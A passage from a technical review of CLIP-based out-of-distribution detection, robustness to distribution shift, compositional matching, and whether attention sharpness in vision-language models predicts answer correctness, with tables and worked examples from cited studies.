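The softmax mattered most for long lists of classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, it raised the average AUROC from 83.6 to 90.8. Ming and colleagues also report FPR95, the share of unknown images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. MCM still accepted 42.7% of unknown images at that threshold, down from 69.1% without the softmax. For a list of car models, the AUROC was above 99.8 with or without the softmax.

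### Whether the text improves detection

Ming and colleagues also tested detectors that use CLIP's image features without its text encoder. For two of these, they trained a linear classifier on the frozen features with ImageNet's labels. One detector uses the classifier's MSP, and the other its energy score, $\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$, where $z_i$ is the raw score of class $i$. Unlike MSP, the energy score depends on the overall level of the raw scores, so adding 10 to all of them raises the energy score by 10 but leaves MSP unchanged.

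| Detector using CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder | Class information | Average AUROC on ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | labelled images | 73.1 |
| MSP | labelled images | 82.0 |
| MCM | class names | 90.8 |
| Energy | labelled images | 92.3 |

MCM outperformed the Mahalanobis distance, which Ming and colleagues emphasise as evidence for combining vision and language. But the energy score, using the same image encoder and no text, did slightly better than MCM. The main advantage of text is that a list of class names can replace a labelled training set, which makes MCM easy to apply to a new task. That doesn't show that comparing images with text is the best way to detect unknown images.

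### Adding negative labels

MCM compares the image only with the classes on the user's list, although CLIP can compare it with any text. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add thousands of labels for other things. Their method, NegLabel, starts with tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database. It uses CLIP's text encoder to measure how similar each word is to the known class names, and keeps the 10,000 least similar words. An image's score is then the known classes' share of the total:

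$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{s}_j(x)/\tau}}$$

Here $\tilde{s}_j(x)$ is the image's similarity to negative label $j$, and $M$ is the number of negative labels. Suppose the known classes are again cat, dog and bird, the negative labels are "crockery" and "granite", and $\tau$ is 0.05. A teapot image with similarities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15 to the known classes, 0.28 to "crockery" and 0.12 to "granite" scores 0.25. A cat image with similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 to the known classes and 0.12 to each negative label scores 0.96.

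The numerator of NegLabel's score sums over all the known classes, so confusing a husky with a malamute has little effect on the score if both are known classes. MCM would score such an image lower because two classes fit it well. On ImageNet-1k, NegLabel reached an AUROC of 94.2 and an FPR95 of 25.4%.

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a long list by counting how many negative labels an image matches. Suppose a known image has a 1% chance of matching each label and an unknown image has a 2% chance. With 100 labels, known images match 1 on average and unknown images match 2, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4, so the two groups overlap heavily. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 200 and the standard deviations are only 10 and 14, so the groups barely overlap. The calculation assumes that matches are independent, but an image that matches "teapot" will probably match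 "crockery" too, so additional labels help less than the calculation suggests.

A negative label can also match a known image by chance. To limit the effect of such matches, Jiang and colleagues divide the labels into groups, compute a score for each group and average the scores.

Later work uses generative models to help choose the labels. *NegAS* (2026), which extends the method to object detection, prompts a language model for candidates but still selects among them by similarity in the embedding space, keeping those least similar to the known classes.

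### How CLIP compares with image-only detectors

*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies a score that combines features of MCM and NegLabel. The score's numerator contains only the best-matching known class, and its denominator includes the known classes and an equal number of negative prompts.

They explain its success by regularities in CLIP's similarities. A known image is usually closer to its own class prompt than to any other, and its best match among the known classes is usually closer than an unknown image's best match. Taking the negative prompts into account separates the two groups further. Lee, Cao and colleagues attribute these patterns to contrastive training, which brings matching images and texts together. The explanation is plausible but limited, because saying that known images match the known classes better nearly restates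 that detection works.

They then compare CLIP with image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k. The table includes the best image-only score for each classifier. MaxLogit is the largest raw score.

| AUROC | iNaturalist (species) | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MaxLogit | 91.9 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| ViT-B/16, MSP | 89.6 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 84.2 |
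| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 95.3 | 91.3 | 88.9 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| CLIP with ViT-B/16 | 95.5 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 88.5 | 92.6 |

The means here are calculated from the four columns because some of the averages printed in the paper differ from these means by up to 1.5 points.

Lee, Cao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's advantage comes from its shared space for images and text. However, the image-only classifiers were trained on 1.28 million images and CLIP on about 300 times as many, so the comparison changes the training data as well as the use of text. Ming and colleagues' energy score, which doesn't use text, reached 92.3 on the same four test sets, almost the same as CLIP's 92.6 in this comparison. Much of the advantage may therefore come from CLIP's image features.

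Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) are also more cautious about CLIP's lead. Their larger survey, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models (those without further training on ImageNet) with 127 models trained without text. They describe zero-shot CLIP as competitive at detecting unknown images and report that its training data affects the results.

### Sensitivity to prompts and image noise

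When Lee, Cao and colleagues reworded the prompts for the known classes, detection tended to get worse the further the new prompts were from the originals in CLIP's text space. The correlation was about −0.42, so distance alone only roughly predicts the effect of a rewording. Negative prompts could also hurt detection. When the known classes were cat and dog breeds, adding "pet" as a negative prompt made detection much worse, because images of those breeds also match "pet".

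Noise and blur in the images usually had little effect, although strong salt-and-pepper noise noticeably lowered the AUROC. Lee, Cao and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to changes in images but fragile to changes in text. However, the two kinds of change have no common scale, so it's hard to say whether the tests were equally severe.

The noise test also doesn't show how a fixed threshold would work for blind users, whose photographs are often blurred, because Lee, Cao and colleagues corrupted both the known and the unknown images. If blur lowers every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but a threshold chosen on sharp photographs will reject more known images.

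### What "unknown" means in these tests

In work with CLIP, an unknown class is one missing from the user's list of classes. Ming and colleagues and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) define it this way because CLIP's pretraining covers so many classes. A teapot is unknown when the list contains only cat, dog and bird, even if the training data included thousands of captioned images of teapots.

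The task is therefore closer to the 2021 study's questions with the correct answer missing from the list than to its tests with unfamiliar images. NegLabel even depends on exposure during training, because CLIP can match a teapot to "crockery" only if it has learned what crockery looks like. A high AUROC on these tests is weak evidence that CLIP would flag an object absent from its training data.

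The test sets can also contain known classes by mistake. Ming and colleagues chose test categories that do not overlap with ImageNet's, but a photograph in a scene category such as "street" can still show a car. Suppose 100 of 1,000 supposedly unknown images show a known class. If a detector separates known from unknown objects perfectly and its threshold accepts 95% of known images, it would accept about 95 of those 100. Its recorded FPR95 would be about 9.5% instead of zero.

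*In or Out?* (2023) reports that many detectors work better than previously thought once accepting an image that contains a known object no longer counts as an error. The paper introduced NINCO, a test set with 5,879 images from 64 unknown classes. Every image was checked by hand for known objects, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

A test set with clean labels can still be easy. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its 655 unknown images from ImageNet-1k's own validation set, so a detector is less able to recognise them by their source. The best of 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 65.0% on these images, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 1.2% on a set of plant photographs from iNaturalist. A detector's good result on the plant photographs may therefore be a poor guide to how well it detects unknown objects in otherwise ordinary pictures.

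### Recognising familiar objects in unfamiliar pictures

CLIP is also known for its robustness, meaning here that it still recognises the listed classes when the pictures change. Comparing accuracies directly can mislead, because a model that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on shifted ones too. Researchers therefore measure effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

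$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ is the trend among ordinary ImageNet models. Suppose such models lose 12 points on a shifted test set. For a model with 75% accuracy on the ordinary test set, the trend then predicts 63% on the shifted one. If the model gets 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points. A model that falls from 85% to 73% has no effective robustness because it loses the same 12 points, even though its accuracy on the shifted set is higher.

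Tu and colleagues apply this idea to ten ways ImageNet photographs vary, extending their earlier conference paper, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024). At the same overall accuracy, CLIP did better than the ImageNet models when an object was unusually large or small, had an atypical colour, shape or texture, or belonged to an unusual subcategory. It did worse when the pose was unusual or only part of the object was visible. Unusual backgrounds affected both groups similarly.

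*The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) also found a weakness with poses. CLIP's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 16.0% when the objects' poses varied. The accuracy of a version trained on five times as many images fell from 31.9% to 15.9%, so a larger dataset didn't fix the problem.

### Training data as the explanation for CLIP's robustness

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in its training images, its use of captions and its contrastive loss, any of which could explain its robustness to distribution shift. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They collected the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained two models with the same image encoder, one on the images and captions with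 CLIP's method and the other on the same images with class labels.

The two models had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to the original CLIP. Starting from CLIP's pretrained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. So language supervision alone didn't make the model more robust when the training images stayed the same.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from training. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned photographs; CLIP trained on it shows higher effective robustness. They first trained an image encoder without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained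 on the full captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

The contrastive loss does not explain the gains either. Several contrastive methods trained only on ImageNet images showed little or no effective robustness. Changing the prompts at test time altered accuracy, but any gain in effective robustness was no larger than a loss of accuracy alone would produce.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse. On this account, captions help indirectly by making it possible to train on varied web images without labelling them by hand. The experiments support this well for datasets of up to 15 million images, but the researchers did not repeat them with CLIP's 400 million. They also did not show which differences between YFCC and ImageNet matter.

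Architecture can still make a difference. Tu and colleagues report that CLIP models with convolutional image encoders were more stable than those with transformers under 3D corruptions, which imitate effects such as motion blur and near focus. Fang and colleagues tested natural shifts, such as sketches and new viewpoints, rather than artificial corruptions, so the two results are compatible. The type of encoder had little effect on detection in Ming and colleagues' tests, where MCM's average AUROC was 90.0 with a convolutional encoder and 90.8 with a transformer of roughly similar size.

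These comparisons concern the image encoder, not attention between image and text. Tu and colleagues come closer to testing that attention by comparing CLIP with LLaVA, which passes features from a CLIP-style encoder to a language model. LLaVA did better on ambiguous images, but it also has the language model's training and parameters, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of relating image and text inside the model.

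### What a single similarity misses

Recognising a class requires less detail than checking a description. For example, "a black cat and a white dog" and "a white cat and a black dog" contain the same words. A model that compares one vector for the image with one for the caption may be unable to tell which animal has which colour.

*Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) tested this with BiSCoR-Ctrl, a set of computer-rendered scenes built on CLEVR. Each example has two images and two captions that differ only in which object has which property, or in the number of objects. A model succeeds only if it matches each image to the right caption and each caption to the right image. CLIP succeeded on 1.4% of the examples, and Perception Encoder (PE), a more recent dual encoder, on 8.5%.

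Both results are below the 16.7% expected by chance. Success requires both correct pairs to have higher similarities than both wrong pairs, which would happen one time in six if the similarities were random. A result can fall below chance when one caption is more similar to both images, regardless of what they show.

The researchers then changed only how they compared the images with the captions. They cut each image into crops, split each caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", and matched every phrase with its most similar crop. The final score is the average similarity of these matches, including one for the full caption.

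Suppose both full captions have a similarity of 0.28 to the image with the black cat. The best-matching crops score 0.30 for "black cat" and "white dog", but 0.24 for "white cat" and "black dog". Averaging each caption's three scores gives 0.29 for the correct caption and 0.25 for the wrong one.

This raised CLIP's result to 24.9% and PE's to 44.7% without further training. About four fifths of CLIP's improvement came from colour, where its score rose from 1.5% to 76.5%. It scored only 4.7% on size, perhaps because a crop of a single object shows little about its size relative to other objects. The encoders' output evidently contained the correct colours, but comparing whole images with whole captions did not make use of them.

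### Adding cross-modal attention to frozen encoders

Miranda and colleagues also trained a four-layer transformer on the frozen encoders' features for individual image patches and words. The patches and words enter the transformer as one sequence, so it adds single-stream cross-modal attention to a dual encoder. The transformer adds 13.3 million parameters, about 9% of CLIP's total.

They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole dual encoder, and with a transformer of the same design that received only one vector for the image and one for the caption. The table shows the results after training on COCO. BiVLC similarly tests the matching of images and captions, but its examples derive from COCO, so it involves a much smaller shift from the training data.

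| Success (%) | CLIP, BiVLC | CLIP, BiSCoR-Ctrl | PE, BiVLC | PE, BiSCoR-Ctrl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.8 | 1.4 | 41.5 | 8.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.5 | 1.4 | 56.3 | 8.3 |
| Transformer on whole-image and whole-caption vectors | 38.4 | 1.2 | 44.6 | 1.9 |
| Transformer on patches and words | 45.7 | 15.1 | 53.3 | 30.0 |

On BiVLC, full fine-tuning did slightly better than the transformer applied to patches and words. On the rendered scenes, only that transformer improved the results. The transformer applied to whole vectors did not, so extra layers alone do not produce the gain. Unlike most comparisons between published models, this one keeps the encoders and the COCO training data the same, so it is unusually good evidence that relating parts of an image to words can help under distribution shift.

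CLIP's improvement is still modest, and its 15.1% does not exceed chance. PE's 30.0% does, but the model still fails on most examples. Adding deliberately difficult mismatches to the training data improved results on the familiar kinds of mismatch in BiVLC but lowered them on the unfamiliar scenes in BiSCoR-Ctrl, to 13.2% for CLIP and 24.0% for PE.

Models can also use local information without learned attention. Matching crops with phrases gave higher scores on BiSCoR-Ctrl than the trained transformer did, although Miranda and colleagues chose the matching method's settings on a development set of similar scenes. *BindCLIP* (2026) proposes another way to match the frozen features. In ordinary attention, several words can all put most of their weight on the same region. BindCLIP also fixes the total weight each region receives, which limits this overlap. It did better than CLIP's single similarity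 score on three tests of whether a caption describes an image correctly, with the largest gain on relations between objects.

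## Whether sharp attention signals a reliable answer in generative models

A generative model such as LLaVA uses attention weights to draw on the image for each word it writes. Researchers often plot these weights over the picture as a heatmap. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models and found almost no relation between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was right. If someone asks one of these models whether a dog is wearing a collar, a heatmap concentrated on the dog is therefore little reason to trust the answer.

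### Measuring attention and reliability

Mann and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL (about 7 billion parameters each) and PaliGemma (3 billion). Their main test was the adversarial version of POPE, a set of yes/no questions designed to make models report objects that are not in the photograph.

For each layer, they averaged the attention from the answer's tokens to every image patch over all heads, then rescaled the averages to sum to one. If $m_s$ is the resulting weight of patch $s$, the entropy of the attention is

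$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$$

Low entropy means sharp attention. With four patches, for example, weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.59, while equal weights give 1.39. Mann and colleagues also measured fragmentation by counting the separate clusters formed by the patches that hold the top 30% of the attention. One cluster scores 0, and three clusters score 2.

Mann and colleagues compared these measures with the model's output confidence (the probability it gives to its answer) and with two other signals. One is a hidden-state probe, a small classifier that predicts whether the answer is right from the model's internal activations at one layer. It learns from answers already marked right or wrong, much like the selector that Whitehead and colleagues trained to decide when a model should decline to answer. Mann and colleagues trained each probe on 60% of the questions,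 used another 20% to choose the layer, and tested on the rest.

Self-consistency needs no marked answers. The model answers the same question $K$ times with some randomness, and the score is the share of the most common answer:

$$\text{SC} = \max_a \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[y_k = a]$$

Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th answer. If seven of ten answers are "yes" and three are "no", the score is 0.7. But ten answers take ten times as much computation as one.

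### Which signals predicted correct answers

The AUROC is now the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one:

| AUROC on POPE | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy and fragmentation | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Output confidence | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
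| Hidden-state probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The sharpness of attention did not predict correctness here. On a larger set of 3,090 questions, which also covered counting and spatial relations, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for fragmentation. The 95% confidence intervals exclude any correlation stronger than about 0.05.

Reducing an attention map to one number could discard useful information. Mann and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on LLaVA's complete maps from all 32 layers, which gave it 18,432 inputs per question. The network reached an AUROC of 0.725, so the maps contain some information about correctness. They may contain more than this result shows, because POPE provided at most 1,000 questions to learn from.

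PaliGemma's attention may also be more informative than the paper suggests. The best combination of attention features explained 8% of the variance in its correctness, a correlation of about 0.28, compared with 0.43 for self-consistency. The 8% figure is probably somewhat inflated because it is the best of several attempts, but Mann and colleagues understate it when they call it "near-random".

### Necessary for the answer without predicting it

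When Mann and colleagues hid the 30% of image patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting visual features even though its sharpness does not indicate whether the answer is right.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and attends sharply to the relevant object for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Hiding the object would make the model get many of the 63 correct answers with sharp attention wrong. But 27 wrong answers also came with sharp attention, so an answer with sharp attention has a 63/90, or 70%, chance of being right, the same as an answer without it.

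A model can find the right region and still answer incorrectly. In one example, LLaVA's attention forms three clusters for a picture of three baseball players, but the model answers "four" with a probability of 0.92. Fragmented attention also need not mean confusion, since attention should form three clusters when there are three players to count.

The masking test has no control with random patches hidden, so some of the loss might come simply from removing 30% of the picture. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) includes such a control for a model with a component that locates relevant regions. On V\* Bench, a set of visual questions, hiding the regions this component attended to lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, compared with 6.1 points for hiding the same number of random regions.

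Ordinary attention does less well in a similar test. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes another way to map what an answer depends on, reports what happened when researchers greyed out an eighth of the picture and asked Qwen3-VL-4B the same question again. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that changed:

| Region removed | TextVQA (text in pictures) | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Most attended, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
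| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Chosen by AnswerMap's method | 53.4% | 22.4% |

On GQA, removing the most attended region did no more damage than removing a random one. The last row shows that the pictures contained regions that mattered, but attention did not identify them. The losses of 8.2 and 11.3 points are therefore weaker evidence that attention is important than they would be with a random control.

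In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) left the pictures unchanged and replaced the attention scores of some heads in layers 18 to 23 of LLaVA-1.5 with random noise. Accuracy on POPE rose from 74.4% to 75.0%, and the average over 20 other datasets rose from 48.7% to 50.7%. Noise in layers 2 to 7 lowered that average to 36.3%. In LLaVA-OneVision, a later model, the average was 67.8% with noise in a limited share of the heads and 30.1% with noise in all the heads of the same layers.

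The exact weights in those later layers are thus partly redundant. This is consistent with the masking test, because earlier layers may already have passed on the information from the relevant patches. The small gains from noise deserve some caution because Xi and colleagues chose the layers and heads by comparing alternatives, and their published comparisons use the same 20 datasets.

### Sharpness and location

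Entropy depends on how the weights are distributed but not on which patches receive them. Suppose the question is about a hydrant. If 0.85 of the attention falls on the hydrant and the other three patches get 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.59. It is still 0.59 if the 0.85 falls on an empty patch of sky instead. Fragmentation has nearly the same limitation, because one cluster in the wrong place scores as well as one in the right place. Even the network trained on complete maps received no information about the question, so it could not directly check whether the attended region was relevant.

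Attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention although they are irrelevant to the text, make sharpness harder to interpret. *AnswerMap* cites 2025 work by Kang and colleagues on sinks in vision-language models to explain why attention in Qwen3-VL-4B barely moved when the question changed. A strong sink can lower the entropy however the remaining attention is spread. Suppose a sink takes 0.85 of the attention in two pictures. In one, the remaining weights are 0.13, 0.01 and 0.01, and in the other they are 0.05 each. The entropies are 0.50 and 0.59. Removing the sink and rescaling the other weights would change them to 0.49 and 1.10. Mann and colleagues describe no step for removing sinks, so their entropy scores may partly measure sink strength.

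Studies of where attention falls give more mixed results. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used images in which people had marked the evidence needed to answer a question. In the deeper layers of several model families, the marked patches received more attention than the others even when the answer was wrong. Highlighting the regions these layers attended to and asking again improved accuracy without any training. This suggests the models had often located the evidence but not made full use of it.

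However, a model can attend more to evidence than to other patches in both groups and still attend to evidence more when its answer is right. Xi and colleagues examined attention between image patches inside the language model and linked two patches whenever the attention score between them was at least 0.1. Patches relevant to the question made up 13.1% of the ends of these links when the answer was right and 4.2% when it was wrong.

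These averages don't show how well the measure would identify individual errors. If the shares were normally distributed in both groups, the gap would give an AUROC of about 0.90 with a standard deviation of 5 points, but only 0.62 with a standard deviation of 20 points. Object size might also contribute to the gap. Small objects are generally harder to recognise, and if links fell at random, objects covering 4% and 13% of the picture would get about 4% and 13% of the link ends.

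Generative models probably fail in two ways. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which attention misses the relevant region and the model guesses, and others in which attention is on the right region but the model describes the wrong attribute. Measuring where attention falls could reveal only the first kind of failure.

Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, identified the image regions that models rely on without using attention weights. They searched for the region whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer and whose restoration to a blurred picture most increased it. For 100 questions, they then judged whether this region was plausible and whether the answer was correct. LLaVA-OneVision relied on plausible regions more often than the other models for most types of question, but it was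 not always more accurate. Cambrian, a model with several image encoders, counted well while often relying on regions that people would not expect. These judgements are subjective and the sample is small, but they are consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that looking in the right place and answering correctly do not always go together.

Xing and colleagues also found that the regions depended significantly on the vision architecture (p = 0.0008) but not on the size of the language model (p = 0.121). The result for size is weak evidence of no effect, because a small test can miss a real effect.

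Attention weights are not a dependable guide to location either. *AnswerMap* asked models to point to an object, then measured the probability that the attention map ranked that point above a random one. This was 0.38 for the best attention layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, below the 0.5 expected by chance, and 0.63 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Liu and colleagues got better results partly by selecting the layers that best matched human annotations. A monitor based on location would also need labels showing which region is relevant, and users' own photographs don't have them.

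### Testing the probe's advantage

The gap between attention (0.50) and LLaVA's hidden-state probe (0.956) exaggerates how much better hidden states are, because only the probe learned from labelled answers. The network trained on complete attention maps with the same kind of labels reached 0.725. The remaining gap of 0.23 is large, but the attention maps had been averaged over heads and rescaled, which removed any information about how much total attention the image received.

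A probe could also succeed partly by detecting whether the model is about to answer "yes" or "no". Suppose a model answers "yes" too readily. It gives that answer 63% of the time and is wrong in 24% of those cases, while only 5% of its "no" answers are wrong. A score that ranks every "no" as more reliable than every "yes" would then have an AUROC of about 0.65. This effect can't by itself explain an AUROC of 0.956, but testing each probe separately on "yes" and "no" answers would show how much it contributes.

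The test sets were small. POPE's had 200 questions (a fifth of 1,000), and Qwen2-VL answered 87.4% of POPE correctly, so the probe's AUROC of 0.971 for that model depends on only about 25 wrong answers. That is enough to show that the probe works on POPE, but too few to make the third decimal place reliable.

On other datasets, the probe had no consistent lead over output confidence. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, a companion paper by an overlapping team, report these AUROCs:

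| | VQA v2, confidence | VQA v2, probe | TextVQA, confidence | TextVQA, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.559 | 0.745 | 0.563 | 0.721 |
| PaliGemma | 0.892 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.852 |

Output confidence performed better in three of these six comparisons, and it needs no labels or access to hidden states. In the paper's collar example, PaliGemma attended sharply to the dog and wrongly answered "no". Mann and colleagues point out that the probe flagged the error. But PaliGemma gave its answer a probability of only 0.546, so a confidence threshold could have flagged it too.

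The low results for confidence on POPE are hard to reconcile with those for self-consistency. If a model answers with a single word, its ten samples are draws from the same probabilities that determine its confidence. Their agreement is then a noisy estimate of that confidence and should not predict correctness much better. Yet self-consistency scored 0.78 to 0.81, while confidence scored 0.53 to 0.55. The companion paper refers to "sampled reasoning paths", so the models may have written out some reasoning before answering, which would explain the gap. If they did not, the researchers may have measured confidence incorrectly.

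Self-consistency can also miss errors that a model makes every time. When all ten answers agreed, they were wrong 9.2% of the time.

It is also unclear what kind of probe produced the best result. Mann and colleagues describe it as linear and recommend layer 31, the last layer, for LLaVA. Elsewhere they give an AUROC of only 0.620 for a linear probe that also appears to use the last layer. The companion paper describes one of its probes as a multilayer network, which might explain the difference.

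### Whether the models differ because of fusion

Mann and colleagues also classify LLaVA as a late-fusion model and PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL as early-fusion models. They argue that late fusion concentrates the information about reliability in a few units near the end of the network, while early fusion spreads it widely. If this were right, a model's design would determine how best to monitor it.

The classification is doubtful, because PaliGemma has the same basic design as LLaVA, with an image encoder, a projector and a language model. Both would count as late fusion under the definition in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, because a separate encoder processes the image first. Qwen2-VL also has an image encoder.

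The paper's measurements don't support the labels either. At each layer, Mann and colleagues converted the hidden state into word scores and looked for the layer that best separated correct from incorrect answers. This was layer 24 of 32 in LLaVA and layer 14 of 18 in PaliGemma, both about three quarters of the way through, but layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2-VL, supposedly an early-fusion model.

The evidence for LLaVA's fragility comes from switching off the five units that mattered most to the probe. Accuracy on 200 questions fell from 54.5% to 52.5%, or four fewer correct answers. On questions about identifying objects, it fell from 100% to 91.7%, a drop that one changed answer in twelve would produce. Switching off ten such units changed PaliGemma's accuracy by 0.7 points and did not change Qwen2-VL's.

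Mann and colleagues then randomly switched off about half the units in one layer of PaliGemma and one layer of Qwen2-VL, with little effect. They report no equally large random test for LLaVA, so LLaVA might be just as resilient. They also intervened in LLaVA's last layer, where no later layer could compensate, whereas the other models had at least two layers after the intervention. Qwen2-VL's accuracy was only 55% before the intervention. If the questions were yes/no, that is close to chance, so the model had little accuracy to lose.

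Several figures in the paper also conflict:

| Reported in one place | Reported elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Switching off single units in LLaVA lowers accuracy by 30.1% on average | It lowers accuracy by at most 0.5 points |
| The POPE test has 1,000 questions | The plots use 2,500 POPE questions per model |
| All changes in PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL are within 2 points | Qwen2-VL's accuracy rises by 3 points in one test and 5 in another |
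| PaliGemma's probe scores 0.834 on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions | The companion paper gives 0.738, the same as for POPE |

PaliGemma's reported accuracy of 96.3% after the loss of ten units is impossible on the stated 100 questions, because every result must be a whole percentage. These errors give reason to distrust small effects in the paper, especially the comparison of architectures. Its finding about sharpness is more credible because it appeared in all three models and is consistent with other studies in which models attended to the right region and still answered wrongly.

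### Errors and abnormal inputs

Mann and colleagues tested whether attention predicts errors on ordinary photographs and questions. Their results don't directly refute the 2021 study's use of the largest attention weight to detect abnormal inputs, because attention could be useful for that task even if it doesn't predict errors on ordinary inputs.

Attention sharpness can show whether an object is in the picture without predicting whether the model's answer is correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about objects that are in the picture and 100 about objects that are not, and gets 85 right in each group. If its attention is always sharp for the first group and always diffuse for the second, sharpness has an AUROC of 1 for detecting whether the object is there but 0.5 for predicting correctness. When a picture has no airliner, "no" is the correct answer to "Is there an airliner?", but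 "What color is the airliner?" doesn't match the picture, and diffuse attention would reveal the mismatch.

POPE's labels would make this easy to test because they record which objects are present, but Mann and colleagues report AUROCs only for correctness. BUTD's earlier results on mismatched pairs were no better than chance without further training. Those results may not carry over to generative models, since BUTD has a single attention step and these models have dozens of layers.

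The probe results may not carry over to abnormal inputs either. Mann and colleagues do not say whether they trained new probes for each dataset. If they did, the results don't show how a probe trained on ordinary questions would perform on blurred photographs or questions with false premises.

### Closed models

Closed frontier models have not been tested in this way because their developers do not release the attention weights and hidden states. Mann and colleagues say that attention might be more closely related to correctness in larger or differently trained models.

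*AnswerMap* uses only a model's output probabilities, which outsiders can sometimes obtain. The method cuts a picture into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether a given object is in it. It then multiplies the "yes" probabilities of each row and column to score the square where they cross. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the square scores 0.72. If the object is absent and the model gives every strip a probability of 0.1, every square scores 0.01.

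On POPE, Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, and the object was absent in 223 of those cases. The highest score in the map separated the false "yes" answers from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.833, without labelled examples. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.78 to 0.81 for self-consistency, which came from other models and also covered "no" answers. The result shows that checking whether any part of the picture matches the question can reveal errors, even though the sharpness of attention did not. The researchers also ran the method on a closed model, GPT-6-sol, through its API, but only to produce a few example maps.

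## Three ways to build a test of robustness to shift

Researchers have tested robustness to shift by corrupting ordinary inputs, borrowing inputs from other datasets, and collecting objects that certain models fail to recognise. The choice of method can change which architecture looks more robust.

### Corrupting ordinary inputs

In *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) corrupted images and sentences from existing datasets. They applied 17 kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, and 16 kinds of text corruption, from typing errors to changes of style. One typing error changed "An orange metal bowl strainer" to "An orange metal bowk strainer". They tested 12 publicly released models on five tasks, such as finding the image that matches a caption, but not on VQA.

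A corrupted sentence should keep its meaning, so they compared it with the original using a sentence-similarity model and tried again if the two differed too much. This check can miss small changes, such as the word "old" added before "orange metal bowl" in one of their examples. If the bowl in the picture looks new, the caption no longer fits, and the example tests how the model handles mismatched pairs instead.

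Their measure, the MultiModal Impact score (MMI), is the share of the original score $s_c$ that a model loses when its score falls to $s_p$:

$$\text{MMI} = \frac{s_c - s_p}{s_c}$$

A model that falls from 80 to 60 has an MMI of 25%. The table gives the average losses on Flickr30K, where the models matched captions with images:

| Loss (%) | Cross-modal attention | Corrupted images | Corrupted text |
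|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | no | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | no | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned | yes | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| BLIP, fine-tuned | yes | 9.2 | 3.9 |
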